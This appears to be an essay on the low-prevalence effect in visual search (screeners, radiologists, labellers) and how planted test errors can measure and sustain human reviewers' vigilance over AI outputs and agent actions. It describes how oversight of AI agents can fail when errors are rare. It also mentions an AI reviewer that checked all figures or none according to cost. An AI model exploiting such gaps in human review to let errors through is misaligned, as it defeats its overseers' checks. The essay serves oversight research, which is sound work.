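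Other researchers have mixed common and rare targets in the same session. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* notes that people miss the rare ones more often, although a general loss of alertness should affect both.

The effect can be very large for extremely rare targets. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a smartphone game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. Players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Lack of practice may explain part of the gap, since players had seldom seen the rarest items. A person reviewing an AI agent's actions has the same disadvantage, and may become good at spotting the agent's common mistakes but still overlook the kind it makes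 once in a thousand actions.

### The same cancers in the clinic and in a test

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the mammograms over nine months, so the share of women with cancer rose only from about 0.3 to 1 per cent. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one sitting.

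The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in their daily work but 12 per cent in the test, even though it lasted about three hours. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that they or a colleague had missed in the clinic.

The radiologists also knew that the second reading was a test, in which flagging a healthy woman had no consequences. This could have lowered their threshold for flagging, regardless of how many cancers the test included. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the difference, because people should try harder for real patients. That is a fair point about effort, but it doesn't rule out a lower threshold.

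The radiologists' false-alarm rate was 27 per cent in the test and 20 per cent in the clinic, which suggests a lower threshold in the test, though the difference could be due to chance. If these rates are accurate, the change in threshold would raise misses only from 12 per cent to about 17 per cent, so the radiologists must also have been worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue in the clinic. But with only 50 healthy cases, the true false-alarm rate in the clinic could have been as low as 11 per cent, in which case the threshold would explain nearly all of the extra misses.

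### A higher threshold and a shorter search

A reviewer reading an AI-written report has to decide whether each doubtful sentence is an error and when to stop looking. When errors are rare, she may raise her threshold for calling something an error and dismiss a doubtful sentence she has read. She may also stop looking early and never read the sentence properly.

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, tested this by gradually changing the share of images with a target during a session. The rarer targets were, the more evidence people needed to report one and the sooner they gave up on images without one. Their sensitivity stayed the same. Eye-tracking evidence in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* supports the idea of a shorter search, because people look at fewer objects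 in each image when targets are rare.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) objected that many of these misses happen because people get used to pressing "absent" and press it before they can stop themselves. When participants could correct their last answer, they caught many of their own mistakes. However, Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, report that this explains misses in easy searches but not in difficult ones. An "undo" button might therefore help a reviewer who approved an agent's request too hastily, but it would not help a programmer who never noticed the fault in a long code change.

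A newer challenge is that people miss rare targets because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 per cent of displays for some people and in 50 per cent for others. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect.

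If that is right, boredom and missed rare errors are closely connected, and a change of task might help with both. But each person saw only one level of prevalence, and the statistical models gave each person a separate baseline accuracy. Those baselines can account for much of the difference between the two groups and make rarity look less important than it is. Dewis and colleagues themselves conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect.

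Using an AI reviewer does not necessarily remove the problem. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked AI-drafted financial figures at different error rates. In almost every review it checked either all the figures or none, and it switched near the point where checking stopped being worthwhile given the costs in its instructions.

### Five bad outputs in a thousand

Suppose that an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and five of them are bad. One reviewer is careful, and another approves nearly everything.

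| | Careful reviewer | Reviewer who approves nearly everything |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs caught | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Good outputs flagged by mistake | 20 | 1 |
| Correct decisions | 979 (97.9%) | 995 (99.5%) |

The second reviewer looks more accurate, although she let through four times as many errors as the first. Someone who approved all 1,000 outputs unread would also score 99.5 per cent. In practice the second reviewer would look even better, because her employer may never hear of the four errors she approved. Her record would then show only one mistake, the good output she flagged.

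The reviewer who caught fewer errors isn't necessarily lazy. The careful reviewer caught three more errors but also raised 19 more false alarms, about six for each extra error. That is worthwhile if the error could harm a patient, but perhaps not if it is a misspelt name. An employer who wants reviewers to flag more, despite the extra false alarms, has to tell them so.

A better measure is the share of bad outputs that a reviewer catches. But if only five of 1,000 outputs are bad, a single catch changes that share by 20 percentage points, and someone still has to find the errors the reviewer missed to calculate it. Planted test items avoid both problems because the organisation decides how many errors to plant and knows where they are.

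### Planting more errors to make people look harder

Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, the software that supplied the fictional threats in the airport studies of baggage screeners. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that the software displays a different message depending on whether the screener finds a projected threat, fails to respond to one in time, or raises an alarm when nothing has been projected. Airports use the results to monitor screeners, and hope that seeing more threats makes screeners better at finding real ones.

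Laboratory experiments give some support to the use of planted test items. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. Chen and Howe report that volunteers searched 1,000 bags, of which 2 per cent contained a target, without feedback. Ten bursts of 40 bags were mixed in, in which half the bags contained a target and the volunteers received feedback. The volunteers then missed rare targets no more often than common ones.

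Participants also gave more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same, because the practice bursts had lowered their threshold for reporting a target. In later tests with baggage screeners and with specialists who check cervical cells for cancer, sensitivity improved too. But the benefit of a burst fades within a few dozen items, so a practice session would do little for a reviewer an hour later.

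Scattering the planted items through the work avoids this. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that scattered items with feedback helped students about as much as a burst of them. In a follow-up with eye tracking, detection of real targets rose from 68 to 76 per cent. False alarms did not rise, but they were already so rare that a small change in threshold would have been hard to see.

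The benefit did not extend to other kinds of error. When students searched for both a T and an O but the planted items contained only Ts, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking showed that planted items led people to look first at shapes resembling the planted target, rather than to inspect more of the display, which may explain the result. A reviewer who often meets planted arithmetic errors may therefore check the numbers more closely but still miss an invented reference.

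Planting on this scale also adds a lot of work. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues added 50 displays with planted targets to 250 ordinary ones, which raised the share with a target from 10 to 25 per cent. To reach 25 per cent in the example of 1,000 AI outputs, an employer would have to add about 327 outputs with planted errors, so reviewers would have about a third more to read.

Chen and Howe tried to make time for planted images by removing the second reader from a mock breast-screening task. Each remaining reader had half as many real images and spent the rest of her effort on planted ones. These readers caught more targets but also raised more false alarms, and the evidence that they were better at telling targets from normal images was unconvincing. In one of the two experiments, the single readers took 22.8 seconds to clear an image, while readers working in pairs took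 13.5. Each experiment had only 13 or 14 main readers and could have missed a modest gain, but Chen and Howe advised against trying the method in clinics.

### Planted items in data labelling

Epping and colleagues ran a test in actual AI work, with 290 people who labelled medical images on a commercial platform. One third of the blood-cell images were planted. The labellers got feedback on those images, and their scores on them decided who won prize money. Of the real, unlabelled images, 20 per cent showed cancerous cells. The researchers randomly assigned the labellers to groups whose planted images were either 20 or 50 per cent cancerous.

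When 20 per cent of the planted images showed cancerous cells, individual labellers missed around 35 to 40 per cent of the cancerous cells in the real images. When 50 per cent did, they missed fewer but gave more false alarms. The employer's choice of planted images in effect set the labellers' threshold for calling a cell cancerous, without any instruction to them.

Having several reviewers vote does not reliably reduce missed errors. In a laboratory experiment where 10 per cent of cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote among seven people missed more. Majority voting amplifies the more common answer, which here was wrong. Letting any one reviewer flag an item would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

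Epping and colleagues also used planted images to correct the labels afterwards. Some labellers estimated the likelihood that a cell was cancerous instead of answering yes or no. The researchers adjusted each person's estimates by comparing them with the truth on the planted images, then averaged nine people's estimates and adjusted the average in the same way. This helped because the group was too cautious. About three quarters of the images it rated around 36 per cent likely to be cancerous were cancerous. When 20 per cent of the planted images were cancerous, yes-or-no votes by nine people missed 28 per cent of cancerous cells, while the corrected estimates missed about 9 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of about 3 per cent.

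This method suits data labelling, where several people can judge the same item and nobody needs an immediate answer. It would be harder to use for an agent's permission requests, which usually go to one person who is waiting to continue her work.

### Can reviewers recognise the test?

If planted errors look artificial, reviewers may learn to spot the fakes, and their scores will be a poor measure of how well they catch real errors. Some airport screeners report that they have spotted projected threats this way. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 images from a large European airport. About one in six images contained a visible flaw, such as a bomb passing through the heel of a shoe or lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray.

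Only the odd angles made threats easier to find, and their effect was small. The airport's screeners missed 11.7 per cent of projected threats, and the researchers estimate that they would have missed 12.8 per cent without the odd angles. None of the radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues reported noticing a planted mammogram, but each saw only about eight in nine months. A reviewer who sees several planted errors a day has much more chance to learn what they look like, especially if the same language model writes them all.

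The choice of errors matters as much as their appearance. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on research papers with 100 planted errors. All the systems had trouble noticing omissions, and all of them missed the same seven errors. Every system would have scored lower on a test with more omissions, and nobody knows which mix of errors best matches real papers. An organisation can reduce this problem by reusing errors that its AI system has made, though it can only reuse those that someone found.

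Planted errors must also be harmless. Evans and colleagues gave their test mammograms fictitious names and kept them out of official reports. Similarly, even if the reviewer approves them, a false draft message must not reach the patient and a planted agent command must not run. Anthropic took this precaution in its test with a dangerous command.

### Measuring a decline over a session

An organisation cannot tell whether its reviewers get worse during a session unless it already knows where some of the errors are. If reviewers flag fewer outputs in the afternoon, they may be missing more errors, or the AI may be making fewer. Comparing reviewers with another checker doesn't answer the question either. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2 per cent of a set of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4 per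 cent. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or the automated reviewer may have applied a stricter standard.

A basic test with planted items would work as follows:

1. Collect realistic errors of several kinds, along with outputs that experts have confirmed to be good.
2. Let software choose at random which reviewer sees each one, and at what position in the session.
3. Record the reviewer's decision and her time on task.
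4. Within sessions of similar length, compare the share of errors caught early with the share caught late.

Placing the planted errors at random positions solves the problem of a changing mix of cases, which weakens most of the court and hospital studies. The planted errors will be equally hard on average all day, so a fall in the share caught must come from the reviewer or her working conditions. The false-alarm rate on confirmed good outputs helps distinguish a higher threshold for flagging errors from a reduced ability to tell bad outputs from good ones. Comparing sessions of similar length, as in the English mammogram study, keeps the same people in the early and late results.

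The test needs more planted errors than an employer might expect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the share of errors caught from 80 to 70 per cent, the employer would need about 290 planted errors in the first half of sessions and 290 in the second. Twenty reviewers who each met one planted error a day would take about six weeks to reach that total. Detecting a fall to 75 per cent would take them more than five months.

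Becker and colleagues suggest that planted items could also show when a particular person needs a break. That is optimistic, because a reviewer whose catch rate stays at 80 per cent all day will still miss one planted item in five, so a single miss at 16:30 is very weak evidence that she is tired.

Planted items also cannot fully serve as both a remedy and a measurement. If they are frequent enough to lower a reviewer's threshold for flagging an error, her score measures how well she works when errors are common, and she may do worse once the planting stops. Evans and colleagues kept theirs rare for this reason. In the example of 1,000 outputs, five planted errors would double the error rate to only 1 per cent.

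Even a clear fall in the share of planted errors that reviewers catch would not prove that tiredness was the cause. To find out whether rest helps, an employer could also choose at random which sessions include a break, then compare how many planted errors reviewers catch afterwards.
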